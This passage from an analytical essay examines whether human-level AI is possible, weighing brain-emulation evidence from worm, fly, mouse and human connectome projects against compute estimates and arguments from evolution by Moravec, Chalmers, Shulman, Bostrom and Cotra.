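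They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory, one of the many courses the system could have taken. They believe that brains and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a single history, however long, need not represent the others. An exact copy would then not help forecast an open and changing world.

This seems to mistake what an emulation is for. A human life is also a single trajectory, and people cope with new situations without having forecast them. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. If so, an accurate emulation that received fresh input from the world should have it too. The emulation would soon diverge from what the original person did, since tiny differences grow. For the same reason, a weather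 model cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris two months from now, but it can still produce realistic Parisian weather. To match human intelligence, an emulation would have to produce realistic thinking, which is a different and much easier task than predicting one person's thoughts.

### How much detail a mind needs

The usual reply to the problem of the 10^26 particles is that a working mind depends on the right organisation at some coarser level, such as neurons, synapses and the chemicals that act on them. Hobbyists run programs for home computers of the 1980s on modern machines without knowing where any electron was in the old chips. They need to reproduce only the logical operations, because the chips' designers made sure that a small change in voltage would not turn a 0 into a 1.

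Nobody designed the brain in this way, so we need evidence that it has such a level. There is a fair amount:

- *Noise.* Heat constantly jostles the molecules in a brain, and many synapses fail to pass on a large share of the signals that reach them. People go on thinking regardless.
- *Interruption.* In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient until the electrical activity of the brain stops. Patients usually wake with their memories and abilities, so these cannot depend on keeping the exact electrical state of the brain going.
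- *Variation.* No two brains have the same wiring, even in identical twins, and yet nearly all of them support language, planning and the rest.

Variation between brains matters most here, because it shows that many different arrangements work. A builder would only have to find one of them, and would not need the initial state of any particular brain. A human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, and it does not specify where each synapse goes, let alone each particle. Producing a mind also takes a living cell to read the genome and years of experience afterwards, but growth produces a working brain without controlling the positions of 10^26 particles.

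On the other side, Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, and they point out that even partial disruptions, such as intoxication with psychoactive substances, impair the brain. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can transform a person's experience for hours. Brains may tolerate random noise and still be very sensitive to particular chemical changes, so a wiring diagram alone might leave out much of what matters.

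This is a good reason to expect an emulation to need a lot of chemistry, though not to expect it to need the quantum state of every particle. LSD works by acting on particular types of receptor, molecules on a cell's surface that respond to chemical signals, and a model could include receptors without tracking individual atoms.

Nobody has yet shown which level of detail is enough, and researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the fruit fly. Chalmers's original second premise, which predicts that we will be able to emulate the brain, is therefore reasonable but uncertain. The premise about the laws of nature is much easier to defend. To reject it, a materialist would have to identify a feature of brain tissue that thinking depends on and that no artificial system could reproduce at any level of detail.

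### Whether an emulation would be human-level AI

Chalmers makes the third premise true almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block deny that the emulation would therefore have a mind, but their objection does not limit what it could do.

"Approximate" has to mean close enough to preserve the quality of the thinking, since a simulation that produced fluent nonsense would also resemble human behaviour in some respects. An emulation would also need senses and a body, real or simulated, or at least a substitute for the signals a brain normally receives.

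A brain emulation would also have only the abilities of one person. Chalmers counts a system as AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, but human-level AI has to match people in virtually all domains, and a copy of a good plumber can't do organic chemistry. This does not seem to defeat the argument, because the emulation could learn, as the plumber could. People might also link emulations of many specialists into one system that passes each problem to whichever is best at it, much as a university brings together human specialists.

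Speed matters too, because an emulation that took a year to produce one second of thought would be useless in conversation. The brain is a physical system that thinks at human speed, but whether a digital computer can do so depends on how much arithmetic the emulation requires.

### What it would cost to run

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so Shulman and Bostrom's figures for a single neuron give an estimate for the whole brain. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, modelling the brain takes 8.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^14. At 1,200,000 FLOP/s per neuron, it takes about 10^17. A more detailed model, which divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the electrical state of each one, would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more again.

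For comparison, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the fastest supercomputer in the public TOP500 ranking at the end of 2024. It ran the standard benchmark at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain | El Capitan's speed compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | about 10^14 | about 20,000 times as fast |
| Electrically realistic | about 10^17 | about 17 times as fast |
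| Many compartments | about 10^20 to 10^21 | about 60 to 600 times too slow |

Companies have since assembled AI clusters with higher nominal speeds. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, at about 10^15 FLOP/s each, add up to about 10^20 FLOP/s. That figure is for the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems use, which might be too crude for some simulations.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much computation would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, whether or not the machine worked like one. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to replicate its performance. Using this method, he found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. Another takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate,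 such as the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole. A third, which he covered only briefly, considers how much information the parts of the brain send one another.

The remaining method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper bound on the computing power needed. It relies on Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) summarises as the claim that erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature, that minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP in a simulation corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s should be necessary. Carlsmith doesn't consider this method airtight, partly because the principle sets no minimum energy for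 operations that erase nothing.

Overall, he thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He stressed that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus.

If these estimates are anywhere near right, the arithmetic is no obstacle in principle, and it may not be much of one in practice. But a computer would also need enough memory and the right software. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Developing software can also take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. The software for an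 emulation would have to come from studying brains, and no amount of spare computing power would replace that work.

### Hardware limits and a 20-watt brain

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that people who discuss human-level AI forget that computation is physical. A chip must move data to where it does the arithmetic, and the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources, while memory takes relatively more. Dettmers says that one could easily make a chip capable of 10^19 FLOP/s, but nobody could supply it with data fast enough to use that capacity.

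He argues that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most modern AI, stopped improving much in performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features engineers could add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. He also holds that each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better chips used to offset that growth, but he thinks they no longer will, so in December 2025 he expected "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

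Even if Dettmers is right and GPUs stopped getting cheaper in 2018, hardware that could do the raw arithmetic of a brain may already have been affordable by then. Nvidia's V100, launched in 2017, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith put its price at around $10,000. Ten of them would supply the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, for about $100,000. Dettmers could fairly answer that a chip's theoretical speed means little if memory can't keep up.

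Dettmers also uses his physical reasoning to argue that human intelligence has reached a limit set by energy, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough food to support a fetus with a bigger brain. If so, the limit comes from digestion and pregnancy, which don't constrain computers. The supercomputer El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, as much as 1.5 million brains.

The comparison also shows how inefficient present computers may be. If the work of a brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, then the brain gets nearly 1,000 times as much computation from each joule as El Capitan does. Brains keep memory and processing in the same place, whereas most computers have to move data between separate memory and processors, which is what worries Dettmers. Engineers may never close this gap with GPUs. But brains are physical objects, so the laws of physics can't rule out equally efficient hardware,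 and human-level AI doesn't have to run on GPUs or on any digital computer.

Dettmers requires true AGI to do physical as well as cognitive work, and he expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world costs too much to collect and many household tasks aren't worth automating. These economic obstacles could make such machines a poor investment, and a shortage of better chips could delay human-level AI for a long time or make some ways of building it infeasible. To establish a permanent limit, he would have to show that people could never build hardware that does what a brain does on 20 watts, even if it used millions of times as much power.

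## Checking that case against brain simulation so far

Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal. The obvious candidate is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Since forty years have not been enough to emulate 300 neurons, it is reasonable to doubt that anyone will emulate the 86 billion in a human brain.

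This record counts against Chalmers's prediction that people will be able to emulate a brain before long. It counts against the weaker premise, that the laws of nature allow an emulation, only if the attempts failed because of a problem that better measurements could never fix.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a model that merely gives the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation has to produce the behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. Building one requires recordings of brain activity, a connectome (a map of the neurons and the connections between them) and a running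 model.

Electrodes in a living animal can pick up each spike, the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to send signals, but only from a few thousand neurons at once. In calcium imaging, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, and film them through a microscope. They have filmed about a million neurons in a mouse this way, but at two frames a second, which is far too slow to separate the spikes. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually at the same time.

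Connectomes come from dead animals. Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, so people have to proofread the result.

The model is a set of equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. A popular choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up incoming signals, gradually loses some of the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Modellers connect the neurons according to the connectome. They use some of the recordings to set the remaining numbers, such as the strength of each synapse, and hold back others to test the model. They can also attach the model to a simulated body and see whether it behaves like the animal.

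Progress on all three varies greatly between species. Apart from the newest fly maps, the table follows Zanichelli and colleagues' account of 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | complete, for about ten animals | about half the neurons | 136 neurons in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | about 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | single circuits |
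| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete, with about 50 million synapses | whole brain, but not every cell separately | whole brain, much simplified |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre out of more than 400 | up to a million neurons | pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | small samples from patients | full number of neurons, guessed wiring |

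### Forty years of the worm

The first worm connectome took 15 years. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the work, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. The resulting map combined parts of five worms and included about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, set out to simulate the animal from the ion channels in its cells up to its muscles. Biologists had measured only a few of those channels, so the modellers borrowed values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't respond to what it touches or smells.

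BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. Its builders checked their neuron models against electrical measurements for only five neurons, and inferred the properties of the rest by grouping similar neurons. They used an optimisation procedure to adjust the connection strengths, which they had not measured, until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model is a real achievement, but it covers one behaviour, while a living worm also sleeps, searches for mates and learns to avoid smells that it associates with harm.

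The wiring map was not enough because it doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts or how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. It often doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, either.

Some signals don't travel along the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry messages between neurons with no synapse between them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the anatomy predicted, because of this signalling outside the synapses. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides. The wiring also varies between worms, and as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two of the same age and sex.

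The missing numbers are hard to get. A small nervous system is easier to map, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to record. To measure a neuron's electrical behaviour directly, researchers have to hold the worm still, cut through its outer layer and record from one or a few cells. Filming a crawling worm is also difficult. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, notes that its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second while its body bends into shapes that no current software can track.

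The forty-year span also overstates how much work has been done. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They also describe a purely statistical approach, in which Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, which suggests how much data is missing.

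The worm is still good evidence that an emulation won't follow soon after a human connectome. It is much weaker evidence that something in a nervous system cannot be simulated, since modellers have never had the measurements that a full attempt would need.

### Has anyone emulated a fly?

The best case for the power of a wiring map comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain. Every neuron had the same electrical properties. Each connection's strength was its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, and whether a neuron excited or inhibited others depended on the chemical it was predicted to release.

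That constant was the only number they fitted. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then stimulated other taste neurons and the antennae's touch sensors in the model, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct, and the model revealed that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

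Because the model used so little fitting, its success is strong evidence that wiring determines much of how these circuits behave. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and the model has no gap junctions, hormones or learning. Its success in flies also may not carry over to mammals. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next, while learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does.

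In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quoted a co-founder's claim that this was the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". It also described Shiu's model as 95 per cent accurate, as if that figure applied to the fly's movements in general.

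The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's model to a virtual body that another group had published. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the legs, while the brain model supplies a few signals for actions such as turning, moving forward and grooming. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the body. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the virtual body, and they call the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. They also warn against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce everything a fly does.

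Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and this is a large omission. According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a fly's motor neurons respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part of the body, and these local loops run through the cord.

Whether Shiu's brain model counts as an emulation depends on the definition. A web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and timing fine enough for spikes. Shiu's model seems to fall short on cell types because it gives every neuron the same electrical properties. Even a model that met all five requirements would only be a candidate until someone showed that it matches the animal. The web edition also discloses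 that Shiu, who co-wrote the survey, holds equity in Eon, which is another reason to want independent tests.

A second wave of claims followed in September 2026, when researchers published a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) that the connectome contains 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years to proofread. Within days, a graduate student posted a video of a fly in Minecraft, apparently steered by the simulated neurons. The outlet concluded that whole-brain emulation was coming within reach of individuals.

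Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and concluded that most do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. One simulated fly appeared to play Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. The fly's creator admitted that it could play only the one track it had learned, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced the behavior, so the fly's wiring hardly mattered. None of these demonstrations is a convincing emulation of a fly, but the new map may well lead to better models because it includes the nerve cord that Eon lacked.

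### Fish, mice and people

Zebrafish larvae may offer a better test, because they are transparent. Researchers have filmed more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and then imaged the same larva's brain with an electron microscope. Modellers of the worm and the fly have mostly lacked activity and wiring data from the same individual. Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026.

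The most detailed models of the mouse brain cover small regions. A 2020 model from the Allen Institute has about 52,000 detailed neurons from the visual cortex, surrounded by simpler ones. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. That looks very unlikely, since nobody has a mouse connectome to start from.

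A team at Fudan University in China has simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. According to Schons, the team used 14,000 graphics chips to run about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. They estimated the wiring from one team member's MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The experiment supports the earlier estimates that computers can handle that many simple neurons, but it does not show that this network can think, just as connecting the right number of transistors by guesswork would not make a working computer.

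### The price of a map

Adjusted for inflation, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches, so proofreading one can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. Schons reports its figures as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading, with the project taking up to 17 years. Proofreading therefore made up well over 90 per cent of the estimated cost.

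Schons says PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the $7–21 billion proofreading cost would fall to roughly $90–260 million. Other researchers expand the tissue with a swelling polymer so cheaper light microscopes can resolve it, or label each neuron with its own combination of proteins so software can tell neighbours apart. Schons now thinks a mouse map might take five years and $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

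A human connectome would cost about 1,000 times as much as a mouse's, or around $100 billion at today's equipment prices. That is less than the Apollo programme cost, adjusted for inflation. Schons guesses that the first human brain emulation will come in the late 2040s, but says he could be off by 20 to 50 years. He also assumes that someone will emulate a much smaller brain first.

### The Blue Brain and Human Brain projects

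Earlier forecasts give good reason to be wary of such dates. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, said in a 2009 talk that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. When the project ended in 2024, its largest detailed model covered only part of a rat's cortex. It had 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of those in a rat's brain, and 14.2 billion synapses.

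Blue Brain began before large connectomes existed, so the team had to work out plausible wiring. Their software filled a volume with realistic neurons, placed synapses where branches came close together, and then removed synapses until their density matched that of real tissue. The finished model's activity resembled animal recordings at the scale of milliseconds, and it reproduced some experiments in which researchers had switched neurons off. However, the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its connections were realistic only in a statistical sense, which meant the model could match the statistics of real wiring and still have the wrong individual connections.

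Markram then helped to launch the Human Brain Project, which the European Union backed from 2013. Its most famous goal was to simulate a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's direction and management. The project changed its leadership and moved towards shared research tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases, new kinds of computer hardware and a data platform called EBRAINS, but it had not simulated a human brain.

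These projects are a strong reason to distrust confident timetables. We can conclude little from them about what is possible in principle, because Markram's teams were trying to simulate brains whose wiring nobody had mapped.

### Measurement, money or principle

The obstacles so far look like problems of measurement and money. Synapse strengths, ion channels and neuropeptides are ordinary physical things, and researchers have measured each of them in some neurons, but they don't have a complete set of measurements for any one animal.

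The hardest problem is recording from large living brains. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record all 70 million of its neurons at a useful speed. If they are right, nobody will soon emulate a mouse by recording its whole brain and fitting a model to the data.

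One proposal is to work out in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its activity, and then apply the results to maps of larger brains. Those maps can be made from dead tissue, which doesn't move, so researchers can examine it for as long as they like. Nobody has shown that this will work for a mammal. But light scattering blocks only one way of getting the data, which is far from showing that the data can't be obtained.

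Many different settings of a model can produce the same recorded activity, so a model might fit every recording and still fail as soon as the animal meets something new. More passive recording may not help, but switching neurons on and off can distinguish models that otherwise look alike.

Nobody has yet emulated an animal, so the optimists' claim that neurons, synapses and a manageable amount of chemistry are enough remains untested as a whole. The worm is the easiest animal to test it on. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons, over thousands of hours of experiments, to measure how each one turns inputs into outputs, and then simulating everything the worm does. If a model with all those measurements still failed to behave like a worm, and adding further biological detail didn't help, critics would have much better evidence for a limit in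 principle than they have now.

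## Building the case from evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without planning it or understanding how it works. According to the argument from evolution, if an unplanned process could do this, engineers who can think ahead should be able to do it too. They would not have to copy a brain, so the slow progress of brain simulation does not weaken the argument.

### Birds and aeroplanes

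In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence. He also thought early aircraft designers had mainly lacked power. With enough power even a roof shingle will fly, he argued, but flying is "heartbreakingly difficult" with an engine too weak for its weight.

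Moravec believed that the computers of the 1970s had the same problem. A PDP-10, the standard machine in AI research, took 160 seconds to subtract the local average brightness from every point of a million-point picture. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 such operations every second, which made the computer about 1.6 million times too slow. He expected that engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years, and that machines might equal people by the next decade.

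*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) warned Moravec that processing power might not be enough. The reply survives in a file marked with the initials of John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. Its writer saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, but he thought existing computers could reach that level if someone programmed them well enough. Both men believed human-level AI was possible, but Moravec emphasized more powerful computers and the writer emphasized better programs.

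The data in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* support Moravec on flight itself. A research assistant collected the power and weight of historical engines. Their power-to-weight ratio improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle on this measure. The essay concludes that the decade in which the aeroplane was invented depended on engines, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

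The essay also explains why the brain's complexity is a poor guide to how hard it is to build intelligence. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, so natural selection favours intricate ways of getting more from a small one. Engineers can often use a cruder design and make it bigger. Before the Wright brothers, people did not understand how buzzards soar without flapping, but aeroplanes turned out not to need to soar. A critic who lists things that brains do and AI systems don't therefore has to show that machines need them and that engineers won't find a way to provide them.

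That seems right, but flight is only one example, and people chose it knowing that it had worked out. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls it weak evidence and would like to see more cases. Fertiliser is another case. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. Chemists have made ammonia on an industrial scale since 1913, but the usual method needs more than 400 °C and over a hundred atmospheres of pressure. As with flight, engineers got the result with a cruder method that uses a lot of energy.

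In both cases they matched only part of what the organism does. An airliner is much faster than a swallow, but it can't land on a twig or refuel by catching flies. Human-level AI has to match people in virtually all domains, so it is more like an artificial swallow than an airliner. The comparison is good evidence that machines can match particular abilities, but weaker evidence that one machine can match them all.

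From cases like these, Moravec also drew the general rule that if something evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He thought the reverse held too, so that we should not expect to find anything in nature that our technology cannot build. That was false in 1976, when no laboratory could build a bacterium from simple chemicals. The rule is more plausible if it covers any technology people might ever have, but then it assumes much of what the argument is supposed to prove.

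### What each version assumes

Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution produced it, we can produce AI before long. Someone could object that evolution had supernatural help or enormous luck, so he suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Believers in divine guidance or extraordinary luck then have to reject the first premise, and everyone else can concentrate on the second.

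Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of defending the second step. Both start from the claim that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, meaning that something similar would evolve on most planets with life. That claim would be false if human evolution was a fluke.

The next premise in what Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from problem difficulty is that anything evolution can do without great luck is not extremely difficult for engineers. The argument depends on this premise, but evolution can't support it, because it is a claim about engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the support has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. They add that someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need to appeal to evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for natural selection.

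The premise is also less obvious than it sounds. Natural selection acts on enormous numbers of variants at once, while engineers try a few and think about each one. A problem that is easy to solve with a vast number of blind trials might be very hard for people who can't run that many.

Their other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, addresses this worry by having engineers run the trials. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. The argument's premise is that we will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past. Whether this is true depends entirely on computing power, and we can at least estimate how much would be needed.

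Neither premise is needed to show only that human-level AI is possible in principle, because that doesn't depend on how clever engineers are or how fast computers get. How lucky evolution was also matters less, since an outcome that occurs on one planet in a billion is still physically possible.

But evolution made brains out of living cells, so the argument from evolution has to assume that the laws of nature allow an artificial system to match what those cells do. The argument from the brain needs the same assumption. A critic who thinks neurons have some power no artefact could have can reply that evolution produced that power. So on whether artificial intelligence can match human intelligence in principle, evolution adds little to the fact that brains exist.

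Evolution strengthens the reply to people who think that no mind could create its equal, since natural selection produced human minds without understanding anything. If computers can simulate every finite physical system, a computer with unlimited resources could simulate a planet where life evolves and repeat the simulation until intelligence appeared.

### The cost of a rerun

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons to estimate how much computation a rerun of evolution would take in practice. Scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and here it means running their brains to see how they behave. Shulman and Bostrom start their count with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers can skip much of what happened earlier. A computer runs on electricity, for example, so engineers don't need to evolve the chemistry that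 powers a cell.

Insects dominate the neuron count. About 10^19 of them are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, together they have 10^24, and allowing a further factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10^25. Humans barely affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

Squeezing a billion years into one year means running all these neurons 10^9 times faster than in life. The cost of each neuron ranges from about 1 FLOP/s, for models that treat groups of neurons as single units, to about 10^10 for models that divide each neuron into many compartments. The required speed is therefore:

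- at the low end, 10^25 × 10^9 × 1 = 10^34 FLOP/s
- at the high end, 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^10 = 10^44 FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The high figure is correct, but the low one doesn't follow from their inputs. It would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, a thousand times less than the least demanding model they mention needs.

The correction strengthens their conclusion that another century of progress would not be enough. They assumed that computing power grows tenfold every 6.7 years. At that pace, a century multiplies it by about 10^15, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of the time from 10^16 to about 10^31 FLOP/s, almost exactly their low figure. Reaching 10^34 would take another twenty years. El Capitan, at 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is about 6 × 10^15 times slower than that.

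These figures are speeds, while estimates of what it takes to train an AI system are usually totals. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a one-year rerun takes between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Spreading it over ten years would require a tenth of the speed but the same total.

Ajeya Cotra made a well-known estimate of the same total in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. She used it as a loose upper limit on the computation needed to train such a system, and gave it a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her inputs. She assumed that the average ancestor had roughly the brainpower of a nematode worm, about 10^4 FLOP/s, that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that evolution with neurons had lasted about 10^16 seconds. Multiplying these gives 10^41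 FLOP. (The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the figure as 10^45, which doesn't match those inputs.)

Cotra's total is close to the corrected low end of the other estimate, partly by coincidence. She allowed roughly 30 FLOP/s for each of a nematode's 300 or so neurons. At that rate, the 10^25 neurons in the other estimate would take about 10^43 FLOP.

For comparison, public estimates put the largest known training run as of the end of 2025, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

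| Computation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020 | about 10^23 |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 |
| Cotra's estimate for evolution | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, cheapest neurons | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 |

Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. Even if a company has since trained a model with a hundred times as much, the figure is still two trillion times that amount.

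A literal rerun of evolution would take more energy than any civilisation like ours could supply. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and draws about 700 watts, so 10^41 FLOP would take about 7 × 10^28 joules. The world uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so this is more than a hundred million years of energy use at the current rate. With hardware as efficient as a brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 watts, the rerun would still take about three million years' worth.

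### Skipping the waste

Nobody would want to rerun evolution exactly, because most of what happened in it had little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give several examples. Immune systems and parasites evolved against each other for hundreds of millions of years. Mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. In dangerous environments, a better ability to learn helped little because most animals died before they could benefit from it, and larger brains used more energy and took longer to mature. Populations also got stuck with designs that were better than any slight variation but much worse than some very different design. An engineer could score candidates on intelligence alone, give them a series of gradually harder tests, and avoid repeating changes that never work.

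The savings they allow for, of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, lead to very different results. Starting from the low total of 3 × 10^41 FLOP, a saving of 5 orders leaves 3 × 10^36, which is still billions of times the size of Grok 4's training run. A saving of 10 orders leaves 3 × 10^31, or about 60,000 such runs. A saving of 25 orders leaves 3 × 10^16, which one H100 could do in thirty seconds.

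That last combination can't be right, since researchers have run far larger evolutionary experiments than that without producing anything close to human intelligence. But reducing the high total by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly what xAI used for Grok 4, and that is harder to rule out. These estimates are too uncertain to support the premise that computers will soon be fast enough. Shulman and Bostrom reached the same conclusion and relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

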